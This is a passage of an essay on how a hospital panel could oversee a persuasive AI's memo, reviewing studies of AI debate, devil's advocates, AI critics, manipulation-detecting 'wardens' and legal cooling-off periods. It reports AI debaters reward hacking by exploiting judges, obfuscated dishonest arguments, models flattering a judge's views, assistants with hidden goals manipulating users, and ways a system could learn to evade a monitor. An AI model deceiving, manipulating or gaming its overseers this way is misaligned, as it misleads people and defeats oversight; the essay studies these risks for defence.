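Earlier experiments help explain these mixed results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had debaters argue about a story the judge couldn't read, and debate beat consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in the same setting that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But when Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tried questions on which the debaters had no information the judge lacked, debate did not consistently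 beat letting the judge answer directly.

Debate seems to help most when it brings out information that the judge lacks and can check. The AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment probably knew most of the facts from training, so the debates had little to add. Judges must also be able to follow the argument. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested AI judges on code, logic and mathematics, and found that debate improved on consultancy only for judges above a certain capability level. Debate may therefore help a panel of intensive-care experts, who know the field but haven't read every patient's record.

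### Flaws that neither debater can find

An honest debater may be unable to show where the opponent went wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people on physics questions, in which the dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

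Their simplest example concerns a number too large to factor in practice. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some value X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that the number has factors, so one of those two steps must be false, but can't say which without factoring the number. The judge therefore sees a debater who objects to an argument but can't name a mistake, and a dishonest debater objecting to a sound argument would look the same. Barnes and Christiano think that a judge might see through this particular trick, but they found no way to tell their physics arguments from honest ones.

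Checking a sample of the steps doesn't help much. If an argument has 200 steps and one is false, a panel that checks 10 at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute responded in 2025 with a procedure called prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones. The estimator assigns each a probability, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then challenges the probability of one claim as too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. A prover that can't locate its own error also can't tell which probabilities are wrong, so its challenges do no better than chance and it gains almost nothing by lying.

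The drawback is that an honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Several independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable, but a long chain in which every step must hold is fragile. If a chain has 20 independent steps, the conclusion is 82% probable when each step is 99% probable, but only 36% probable when each step is 95% probable. Moral arguments often have this form, with a principle, a comparison of cases and several claims about consequences that all have to hold, so the procedure would reject some sound moral arguments along with the unsound ones.

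The guarantee also applies only once training reaches an equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing its strategy. Even then, the debaters may be dishonest on a small fraction of questions, and the bed rule could be one of them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a newer procedure that makes honesty the best strategy on every question. But these are theorems about idealised debaters. Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game and reported misaligned incentives in *When Debate Fails*, even though they had designed the rewards to match the theory.

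### Debaters that learn to exploit the judge

Training a debater to win teaches it to use whatever persuades judges, which may include tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about who committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use a trick, such as padding, jargon, logical fallacies or leaning on the first piece of information the judge had seen. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong, by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

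Two features of the study's design probably made the tricks look more effective than they would be in a live debate. Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's text unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick. Irving and colleagues' answer to manipulation is that an opponent can win by exposing it.

There is some evidence that exposing a trick would help judges. Asked after their verdict, only 88 judges, about 30% of those who had read a rewritten debate, correctly named the side that had used a trick. These judges had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. But some of them may have named that side only because they had already voted against it.

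Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Order may not explain all of this difference, because each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order and the culprit may have been easier to spot in some stories than in others. An earlier experiment with an AI judge found an advantage for the second speaker instead. Having both sides give their statements simultaneously avoids either advantage, and the hospitals could adopt this at no cost.

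*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debaters learn such tricks by themselves. The models were trained on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI as the judge. When a single model tried to please the judge, its ratings kept rising, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell. It learned to impersonate others and to write things like "The judge is convinced". Training with an opponent reduced this problem. When the judge was weakened, adding one more rebuttal brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge and no extra rebuttal.

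An opponent doesn't remove the incentive, though. In another training experiment that Carro and colleagues cite, debate improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The researchers who ran it could see this because they knew the right answers.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, expect more capable debaters to lead judges to more accurate verdicts, as long as the debaters' ability to refute grows along with their ability to argue. If their skill at using tricks grows faster than their skill at exposing them, judges could do worse with more capable debaters. Judges also have to be able to recognise a good refutation.

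### Two copies of one model

Irving and colleagues want debaters of equal strength, because a strong liar can beat a weak but honest opponent. Two copies of the same model are equally strong, but they also share mistakes. Suppose the bed system, like the honest but mistaken AI in Wei Dai's example, gives too much weight to arguments from fairness between strangers. The copy defending the rule would overrate the same arguments and might concede the premise it should attack. In that case, the panel would not hear the error disputed, however lively the debate.

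A second model from another company is one remedy, though it may share the first model's blind spots if both were trained on much of the same text, and models also differ in skill. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) had four models debate 145 questions, many of them moral dilemmas, before an AI judge. In the simultaneous debates, every pair argued both sides of each question, yet OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of the time. If a hospital had set o3 against one of the weaker models just once, the verdict might have reflected which side o3 was assigned. The hospitals could hold the debate twice, with the models swapping sides, and put little trust in a verdict that changes with the swap.

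Swapping the models wouldn't correct for what they already believe. The 2025 study first established each model's view by asking every question several times in different wordings. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth. But if both models hold the same mistaken view, the wrong side has the advantage however the hospitals assign them. It is hard to say how large this advantage is. When a second AI compared single arguments, it rated those that went against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant.

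Letting the debaters choose their sides, as in the original proposal, creates a different problem. When the researchers told the models about a judge whose outlook conflicted with the models' own view, the models often switched to the side the judge would like. Two debaters free to choose might therefore both argue for the side the panel already favored. Assigning sides guarantees that someone opposes the memo, although a critic who believes the opposing case may argue it better.

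### When there is no answer key

All the accuracy figures above come from questions with known answers. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues left out moral and political disputes because those disputes have no known answers, so a change of view wouldn't show whether people had become better judges. Irving and colleagues had noted earlier that someone could accept that debate works for telling cats from dogs in a picture but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They asked whether argument could move people away from moral feelings that were wrong to begin with.

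The lack of an answer key matters less for the parts of the bed dispute that hospital records can settle. Liu and colleagues found that judges who cited physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The gap may exist only because more careful people are more likely to mention evidence, but it fits the earlier finding that debate works best when it supplies information judges can check.

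The rest of the dispute is about how much weight each consideration deserves, and the panel can check arguments about that against little except its own reactions to particular cases. An opposing AI can still help by supplying cases. It might ask whether the memo's reasoning would also allow doctors to take a bed from someone with a 40% chance of survival and give it to someone with a 60% chance. If the members find this unacceptable, they have learned that they don't fully accept the memo's principle. But their reaction could be mistaken, and a skilled debater could choose cases that provoke the reaction it needs.

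Debate might also leave a panel's views unchanged. Lyu and colleagues' deontological and utilitarian models shifted people's views by about the same amount, but nobody heard both. If the two effects cancelled out, panel members would keep their earlier views, right or wrong, and sound moral arguments would lose their influence along with unsound ones. Something similar may have happened in the 2025 debates on moral questions. The AI judge gave 24 verdicts on the simultaneous debates about each question, and on average about 85% favoured the same side, whoever was arguing. The researchers suspect that the judge's prior views drove many of the verdicts, although one side may sometimes have had the better case.

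Another difficulty is that both sides may be partly right. The memo could be right that time of arrival shouldn't decide who lives, and its opponent could be right that doctors' predictions are too unreliable to use instead. The best rule might be a third one, such as allowing a transfer only when two doctors from outside the case agree that the first patient can't recover. Debaters who have fixed sides and are rewarded only for winning have no reason to suggest such a rule.

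The hospitals can reduce this problem by changing the question. Barnes and Christiano had their debaters argue over which answer was *better*, and let them propose alternatives as they went. Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward a debater who successfully argues that the question can't be settled. The panel could also vote on each disputed premise separately, without declaring a winner. Its members might agree with the memo about fairness and with its opponent about the reliability of doctors' predictions, which would give them a reason to rewrite the rule and a list of records to check first.

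## Does an assigned critic help, and does it matter whether the critic believes it?

In a debate, the panel chooses between two outside advocates. The hospitals could instead include a single critic in the panel's own discussion, for example by having the chair make one of the five members devil's advocate. The role comes from the Catholic Church, which from 1587 had someone argue against each candidate for sainthood, for instance by claiming that the reported miracles were fraudulent.

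### What assigned critics achieve

Management researchers have tested assigned critics in experiments on business strategy, often alongside dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose an alternative plan. By the late 1980s they had found that groups using either method made better decisions than groups that sought a consensus. To explain this, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with that of its own members. Groups with a devil's advocate made significantly better recommendations, based on better assumptions, than their average member. This is a fairly easy standard to meet, because a group could meet it just by adopting its best member's plan.

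According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry also both beat approaches in which groups rely on an expert and nobody argues back, which is close to the position of a panel that hears only the memo.

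An assigned critic can also slow a group down. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* reports an experiment with 25 groups in which devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, but groups using it took longer to produce a plan.

Little of this evidence comes from hospitals. Jabaley, Brummell and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict in intensive care units*, recommend that clinical teams appoint a devil's advocate, but they consider the benefit plausible but not demonstrated. The closest clinical evidence they found is that doctors diagnose misleading cases more accurately when someone prompts them to consider alternatives to their first idea.

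### Why a sincere dissenter may do more

The Catholic Church abolished the traditional office of devil's advocate in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), suspects that his attack led to better scrutiny of the evidence, even though the Church decided his argument was irrelevant.

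Nemeth had already compared sincere and assigned critics in a laboratory experiment begun in 1998. Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. The options ran from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and every participant favoured less than $150,000. The experimenters had scripted all the messages that seemed to come from the other three. Two of the three agreed with the participant. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one after the experimenter asked them to play devil's advocate. The sincere and assigned critics used the same arguments.

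Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts defending the view they already held.

A more convincing devil's advocate might have done better, so *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) varied what the group knew about the critic. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same scripted objections in every group. In one condition, the objections were presented as her own opinion. In the other three, the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and the group either didn't know her real opinion, knew she disagreed with her own arguments, or knew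 she believed them.

Only the sincere dissenter led participants to suggest more and better solutions. The three devil's advocates did equally poorly, even though everyone knew that one of them believed what she was arguing. So belief wasn't enough, and something about being assigned the role took away the benefit.

Nemeth argues that people treat a role-player differently because they can't change a role-player's mind. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she says you can't argue with someone who is pretending. A persistent, sincere opponent forces people to consider that they might be wrong. But in Tomaino's experiments, people who saw little point in arguing with a chatbot became easier to persuade rather than more attached to their own view. Perhaps people discount arguments they know someone was told to make.

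Neither of Nemeth's experiments used a problem with a correct answer. They measured the number and balance of people's thoughts and the number and quality of their solutions, but not whether anyone reached a better verdict. A panel that considers both sides more evenly might still abandon a sound rule. The results are also compatible with Schwenk's, since an assigned critic can be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one.

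Timing matters for the bed panel because people tend to defend their first view. If the members already agree with the memo, a devil's advocate may only help them rehearse its arguments, and they will then feel that they have tested it. The chair would do better to bring in the critic before anyone takes a position.

A sincere dissenter also needs colleagues who will listen. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* (Curşeu, Schruijer and Fodor, 2017) reports on 92 groups of students who drew maps of how the ideas in their course fitted together. Where members felt accepted by their group, each extra point of reported dissent was associated with a map score 1.50 points higher (the average score was 3.89). Where acceptance was low, the difference was 0.25 points and could have been chance. The finding is only a correlation, and it appears only after adjusting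 for other differences between the groups.

Intensive care may not provide such a climate. Jabaley and colleagues cite a survey of 323 units in 24 countries in which 71.6% of staff reported a conflict in the previous week. Doctors consistently rate collaboration more highly than nurses do, so a doctor chairing the panel could easily overestimate how free a nurse feels to object.

### AI critics in group discussions

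An AI critic can disagree without risking relationships with colleagues. It may also argue better than a reluctant human, since people assigned to defend a view they don't hold often do it superficially, as *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes.

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of an AI critic using GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. Groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from a simple prediction program. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier offences out of the program's training data. The program was right 66% of the time overall but only 48% of the time for these defendants. The AI critic opposed either the program's prediction or the group's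 majority view, and it either asked a few critical questions at the start or took part in the whole discussion.

A critic that opposed the program throughout the discussion significantly improved how well groups judged when to rely on the program, while critics that opposed the majority made no significant difference. An overseer's critic should therefore probably target the system's argument rather than the panel's majority view. However, the improvement came mainly on ordinary cases, not on those where the program was least reliable and the groups most needed help.

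The people who worked with this most useful critic made the best decisions but gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings. If the hospitals let the panel decide whether to keep its critic, the panel might drop a good one.

In a larger experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three strangers choose the best of three job candidates by text chat. Each member knew some facts that the others didn't, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the discussion and could summarise it, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. After each message, it scored how useful each intervention would be from 0 to 100, and it intervened only if the highest score was above 70. The devil's advocate score rose when members agreed quickly without exploring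 alternatives.

All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of groups without the AI and 56.5% of groups with it. The AI had no access to the candidates' ratings and didn't know the right answer, so it could help only by improving the discussion. The AI's messages worked equally well whether it sent them to the whole group or privately to each member, with 26 of 46 groups correct in each condition.

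It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the devil's advocate, because the same groups also received summaries and prompts. The measure also rewarded unanimity. Groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, and they sent roughly 60% more messages expressing agreement. More agreement helps when the combined evidence points to one answer, but it could do harm if the panel's problem is that everyone is drifting towards the memo. Such systems also don't always work. Córdova and colleagues report that *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested AI facilitation with 281 groups and found that it increased information sharing but didn't reliably make decisions more accurate.

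An AI could also help a sincere dissenter be heard. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes a system that takes the view of a member who is afraid to speak up and presents it as the system's own, so nobody would know who objected. But *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared an AI that paraphrased members' messages with one that generated its own counterarguments, and found that the paraphrasing often left people feeling less safe and less satisfied, while the AI's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere.

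An AI critic can make a dissenter feel less alone even when it doesn't change the outcome. A junior participant quoted in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) was relieved not to be the only one with a different opinion. Another thought the group might as well save its energy if the decision came out the same anyway.

### Wardens that watch for manipulation

A warden only warns the person of manipulation and doesn't oppose the proposal itself. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 120 people, who each talked with AI assistants about four decisions: whom to hire, which business plan to present, where to invest and how much file access to allow. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the assistant had a hidden goal and tried to steer the person towards a worse choice, while in the other two it was honest. Only some participants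 had a warden.

The manipulative assistants got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Their success rate fell by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios and by 19 points in the hiring scenario, where the drop could have been chance. The warden was an ordinary commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, weaker than the manipulating model, Gemini 3 Flash. The warden couldn't block messages or see the assistant's private reasoning.

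The warden also raised false alarms. People talking to an honest assistant made the right decision 8.6 points less often when they had a warden. In the hiring scenario, the warden too often flagged a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment scenario, it flagged the honest assistant's case for the best average return as possible manipulation, which reinforced some people's existing wish to avoid the worst outcome. In the file-access scenario, the drop was less clearly harmful, because people usually offered narrower access instead of refusing. In the business-plan scenario, people with a warden made better decisions.

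These mistakes would matter for the bed memo, because any serious moral argument weighs one consideration against another and tries to change the listener's mind, which the warden misread as steering. Wachowiak and colleagues had instructed the warden to look for pressure, suspicious claims, attempts to bypass procedures and signs that someone was "being swayed inappropriately". But a panel member who has heard a sound argument may look much like one who has been misled, and an AI that is honest but mistaken may show none of these signs.

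The researchers also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI models replaced the human users. Across seven families of models and 14 scenarios, manipulators succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden. A warden no more capable than the simulated user reduced this to 13.5%, and one as capable as the manipulator reduced it to 10.8%. The weaker warden gave most of the protection of the stronger one, which is encouraging for overseers whose best trusted model is weaker than the system they oversee. However, the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did.

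The warden helped users tell honest assistants from manipulators, as well as making them more suspicious. After statistical adjustment, adding a warden cut manipulators' success rate with simulated users from 32.2% to 7.4%, while the rate of right decisions with an honest assistant fell from 93.0% to 82.3%. If we treat these figures as rates of wrongful and correct acceptance, d′, which measures how well users told the two apart, rose from about 1.9 to 2.4. In the experiment with people, the warden widened the gap between the two rates by about 26 points.

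But the manipulators' instructions didn't mention a warden. A system could learn from experience which arguments trigger warnings and avoid them, and nobody has yet tested the warden against such a system.

### Specific warnings and general labels

A warden's messages explain what seems wrong with a particular request and recommend a response. A label that only discloses an attempt at persuasion is much easier to produce, but seems to do little. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked one of these about 20% of the time. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. When the researchers also warned people beforehand that the chatbot would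 promote some books, and labeled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one. The difference of 5.7 points could have been due to chance.

The two studies aren't directly comparable. A sponsored book might be just as enjoyable as any other, so people had little reason to avoid one, whereas the warden's users risked making a worse decision. Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations provide a better comparison. The manipulators' success rate was 23 points lower when the warden could give reasons for its warning than when it could only say that there was a risk. The users were simulated, and nobody has repeated the test with people.

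A general notice would probably add even less for overseers, because the panel already knows that an AI wrote the memo to argue for changing the rule. The members need to know about specific problems, such as the memo's third claim leaving out how often doctors' predictions of death are wrong.

Salvi and colleagues also told some chatbots to hide their intentions. These chatbots were less persuasive than those that persuaded openly, with 40.7% of people choosing a sponsored book. But only 14.6% noticed any bias, compared with 22.3% when the chatbot persuaded openly. A warden trained to notice pressure might also miss gentle pressure from a system.

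### Choosing a critic

If the hospitals can find someone who sincerely opposes the change, Nemeth's results favour inviting that person over assigning a critic. This could be a doctor who has seen patients recover after others gave up on them. The hospitals should recruit the critic before the memo circulates, because a persuasive system might leave no dissenters on the panel. But a human critic will probably argue less well than the system, given how far even champion debaters trailed an AI. An AI assistant could help the critic search the records and draft replies.

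Nobody knows whether an AI critic counts as sincere in the sense that matters. Chiang and colleagues hoped that language models would offer "genuine opposing viewpoints", but a model told to object looks more like a devil's advocate. The hospitals could instead ask several models what they think of the rule, without assigning sides, and choose one that opposes the change. Its objections would at least not come from an instruction to object. No experiment has compared the two kinds of AI critic.

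Using a copy of the bed system as its critic is riskier than the simulations suggest. The strongest wardens in the simulations were the same models as the manipulators, and they did well, but the manipulators were following an instruction that the wardens hadn't received. A copy of the bed system would share any bias from its training, as two copies in a debate would. A model from another company is therefore safer, even if it is somewhat weaker.

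The hospitals must also decide when the critic speaks. If it comments on everything, it may exhaust the panel, and members will learn to skim its messages. If it waits for an invitation, members who find the memo convincing will see no reason to invite it. Córdova and colleagues' threshold avoids both problems, but it relies on the AI to judge when criticism would help. For the few decisions that could lead to deaths, a fixed rule that every proposal to weaken a protection for patients gets a critic is more reliable, however obvious the case for a proposal seems.

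### Who checks the critic?

An AI critic can mislead the panel too. If it overvalues existing rules, it will defend the bed rule against a sound objection, and the members may trust it because its job is to protect them. Participants in the warden experiment rated their trust in their warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, although it sometimes led them away from the right decision. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a warden might be more suspicious of some value systems than of others. In a moral dispute, such a warden would be taking a side while appearing only to watch for manipulation.

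Adding a second AI to watch the first raises the same problem with the second, so it is more useful to make the critic's claims easy to challenge. In the experiment, the warden's warnings were private, so an honest assistant couldn't answer a false accusation. The hospitals could show each warning to the whole panel and let the bed system reply after the members have discussed it. Making the warnings public seems unlikely to reduce accuracy much, since Córdova and colleagues' groups did equally well with public and private messages, and participants preferred the public ones. However, a system that sees the warnings can learn what triggers them. One compromise is to release only the warnings that bear on the decision and have someone outside the panel regularly read the rest, including the conversations in which the critic gave no warning.

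## What have legal cooling-off periods achieved?

Opposing AIs, critics and wardens all add to what the panel hears. The hospitals could instead leave the argument unchanged and wait before acting on it. Legislators have required such delays for decades, mostly to protect people from salespeople.

*Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009), a study by the Australian state's consumer protection agency, Consumer Affairs Victoria, gives three reasons for having cooling-off periods. A salesperson may pressure someone into buying, especially at home, where the buyer can't walk away. Excitement, grief or another passing emotion may lead people into choices they soon regret. Buyers may also lack information they could get within a few days, such as what competitors charge.

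All of this could happen to the bed panel. The system might tell the members that patients will die tonight unless they act, or the members might vote while upset about a recent death, before anyone has checked the records. But a delay helps only if it lasts until the feeling fades or the information arrives. In Victoria, people rarely use their right to cancel contracts with builders and retirement villages, because these purchases take so long that anyone with doubts drops out before signing. Similarly, a delay may add little for a panel that has already discussed the memo for weeks.

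The law uses both mandatory waits before people commit and rights to cancel afterwards. In 1968 the US House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms three days before a borrower pledged a home as security. Negotiators from the two chambers changed this to a right to cancel within three days afterwards, and their report didn't explain why. Both versions gave borrowers three days to think, but under the final one they had already signed.

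### How often people cancel

In 2010, research assistants for the law professor Jeff Sovern phoned 1,875 American businesses that probably had to give customers three days to cancel. Only 200 businesses, mostly home-improvement contractors, answered questions, and 155 of these said they gave customers written notice of the right to cancel. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reports that 35% of the 155 said customers never cancelled within the three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did.

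Customers seemed more likely to cancel when sellers told them in person that they could. Among sellers who gave only the written notice, 53% said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right to cancel aloud. Many people don't read notices, and hearing about the right from the seller may make cancelling feel acceptable. But sellers chose whether to mention it, so those who did may have differed in other ways. All the figures also depend on sellers' memories, and the pushiest sellers may have been the least willing to answer.

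Buyers may rarely cancel because most are content, so a low cancellation rate doesn't prove that the right is useless. In a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 American consumers, nobody had used the right to cancel a doorstep sale, but only 28 people were less than very satisfied with what they had bought. The right might also discourage pressure selling. Sovern doubts this, because buyers cancel so rarely that a dishonest seller has little to fear.

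People do cancel in some markets. In a survey of 1,500 Victorians, Consumer Affairs Victoria found that 8% had used a right to cancel in the previous two years, or nearly one in five of those who had made a purchase covered by the rules. Most had cancelled a gas or electricity contract. Nearly half cancelled within three days of signing, and 92% paid nothing to do so. Cancelling is presumably easier when it costs nothing and the customer can stay with the old supplier.

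Sovern suggests several psychological reasons why people keep what they have bought. In one experiment, researchers gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, and about nine in ten of each group refused to swap. People tend to discount evidence that a decision was wrong after they have made it. They also overestimate how likely they are to use a right to cancel, so having one can make them more willing to buy. A dating agent in Victoria, Australia, said of the cooling-off period, "It definitely helps them commit." A panel member with doubts might likewise vote for the memo's proposal because the panel can still withdraw it, and then never suggest withdrawing it.

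The persuasion may also continue during the cooling-off period. Another dating agent told the Victorian researchers that about three clients a month tried to cancel, but only one in three did so after the agency talked to them. The bed system could do the same if it were allowed to contact the members before the deadline.

Of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about the cost of a right to cancel, 83% said it cost them nothing or very little. But many traders don't start work until the cooling-off period ends, so even customers who are sure of their decision have to wait. Some car dealers in Victoria avoided the delay by having buyers waive the right, in as many as 30 to 40% of sales. They often produced the waiver form only when the buyer came to collect the car.

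Longer waits can provoke a backlash. A 1974 American law made home buyers wait at least 12 days between receiving information about the costs and completing the purchase. Angry buyers mobbed a senator at a football game, chanting against the law, and later rules cut the minimum to one business day.

### Waiting for a handgun

A mandatory wait doesn't rely on anyone using a right. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, studied American laws that make people wait, typically two to seven days, between buying a handgun and receiving it. They compared how gun deaths changed between 1970 and 2014 in states that adopted a waiting period and in other states, adjusting for factors such as poverty, age and alcohol consumption. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 a year in an average state.

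States that chose to adopt a waiting period might have been changing in other ways, such as in how they policed. The researchers therefore also looked at 19 states that had a wait only because a federal law, the Brady Act, imposed one between 1994 and 1998. They again estimated a 17% fall in gun homicides. The Act also required background checks, which the researchers adjusted for separately. Homicides without guns didn't change significantly, so people don't seem to have switched to other weapons. The evidence on suicide is weaker. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11% in the main analysis, but this result didn't hold up when the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend.

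Anger that passes before the gun arrives is a plausible explanation for the fall in homicides. Luca and colleagues cite a finding that domestic violence rises by 10% when the local football team unexpectedly loses. But they had data on deaths, not on buyers' states of mind, and some would-be killers may instead have lost their opportunity or decided not to buy a gun. The study also didn't measure the harm to people who want a gun quickly for self-defence, a common objection to these laws.

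Preventing a homicide is almost always good, but the hospitals can't assume that preventing a change to the bed rule is. If a wait led the panel to make 17% fewer changes, the hospitals would still need to know whether the abandoned changes would have been mistakes.

### Divorces that couples don't complete

Starting in 2004, local courts in South Korea required couples to wait between filing for divorce and receiving it, and the wait later became national law. Because courts adopted it at different times, Lee (2013), in *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce*, could compare courts that had the wait with courts that didn't yet. Divorces fell significantly, but the number of filings didn't, so the wait seems to have stopped some couples after they filed rather than discouraging them from filing. Some of those couples may have reconciled, and others may have separated without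 divorcing.

China introduced a 30-day wait in 2021 for couples who register a divorce by agreement. In *The Impact of Divorce Cooling-Off Period on Registered Divorces*, Zheng, Niu and Chen estimate that the wait reduced these divorces by about 2.6 million a year and conclude that it achieved its purpose of reducing impulsive divorces. Their evidence is weaker than Lee's because the rule took effect during the pandemic and across the whole country at once, which left no region without it for comparison. Their count also leaves out couples who divorced through the courts instead.

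Even if the wait caused the whole fall in divorces, the fall doesn't show how many of the prevented divorces would have been impulsive. Either spouse can withdraw the application during the 30 days, and it lapses unless both return together within the next 30. Some couples presumably changed their minds, but in others one spouse may have blocked a divorce that the other still wanted. Supporters emphasise the marriages the rule may save, while critics worry about people trying to leave violent ones.

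### Changed minds and practical burdens in abortion

Researchers studying abortion have asked people directly whether waiting changed their minds. Supporters of waiting periods say the delay gives women time to reflect on a serious decision and may prevent abortions. Opponents say it burdens women who have already decided.

Utah requires women to attend an information visit at least 72 hours before an abortion. For *Utah's 72‐Hour Waiting Period for Abortion* (2016), Roberts, Turok and Belusa recruited 500 women at these visits and interviewed 309 of them three weeks later. By then 86% had had an abortion and 8% were no longer seeking one. Most of the rest had miscarried, had discovered they weren't pregnant or were still trying to get an abortion. One woman was still undecided, and the wait had pushed another past the clinic's limit on how late in pregnancy it would perform an abortion.

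Twenty-seven women were no longer seeking an abortion, were undecided or had missed the limit, and most of them had doubts before the wait began. At the first visit, 11 had said they would prefer to have the baby, nine had preferred an abortion but felt conflicted, and seven had preferred one without feeling conflicted. The study had no comparison group without a wait, so some of the 27 might have made the same choice anyway.

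The anti-abortion group Secular Pro-Life interprets the same data differently in *Utah’s 72-hour waiting period prevents abortions*. It points to a woman who cancelled about two days after her information visit, and notes that nearly two-fifths of participants never completed the follow-up. Those women could have changed their minds more often than the others, or less often.

A second analysis of the Utah women, *Do 72-Hour Waiting Periods and Two-Visit Requirements for Abortion Affect Women's Certainty?*, examined how the law affected their certainty about the decision. The wait made no difference for 74%, while 17% became more certain and 8% less. The information visit had more effect, making 29% more certain and 8% less. Most of the changes in either direction were among women who felt conflicted at first.

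In *Abortion Waiting Periods and Decision Certainty among People Searching Online for Abortion*, Jovel, Cartwright and colleagues (2021) followed 750 people from all 50 states for four weeks. Those in states with waiting periods didn't become significantly more certain. People still seeking an abortion after four weeks had become less certain. Delay may have caused this, or people with growing doubts may have taken longer.

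The law also had effects unrelated to reflection. The Utah women who had abortions waited eight days on average rather than three, most often because no earlier appointment was available. The extra visit cost participants an average of $44, and 6% had to tell someone about the abortion to attend. Among the 34 women who were still pregnant at the follow-up, 24 said they had changed their minds, but 16 gave the cost of the procedure as a reason (they could give more than one). Roberts and colleagues also cite earlier research in which 24-hour waits didn't affect abortion rates, but two required in-person visits were associated with fewer abortions and more travel to other states. A fall in abortions after a new law may therefore be due more to the extra trip than to the time to think.

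People who disagree about abortion will also disagree about whether a fall in abortions is good, and the data can't settle that. Greater certainty wouldn't settle it either, since people can be certain and wrong. The bed panel, for example, might spend two weeks becoming more certain of an unsound argument.

### Should the panel's decision lapse unless it votes again?

Waiting periods seem more likely to affect passing emotions and existing doubts than settled convictions. A moral argument may produce a conviction that lasts longer than a two-week wait, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiment. A wait would therefore help the panel mainly if the memo had made its members feel rushed, if some already had doubts, or if someone used the time to check the argument.

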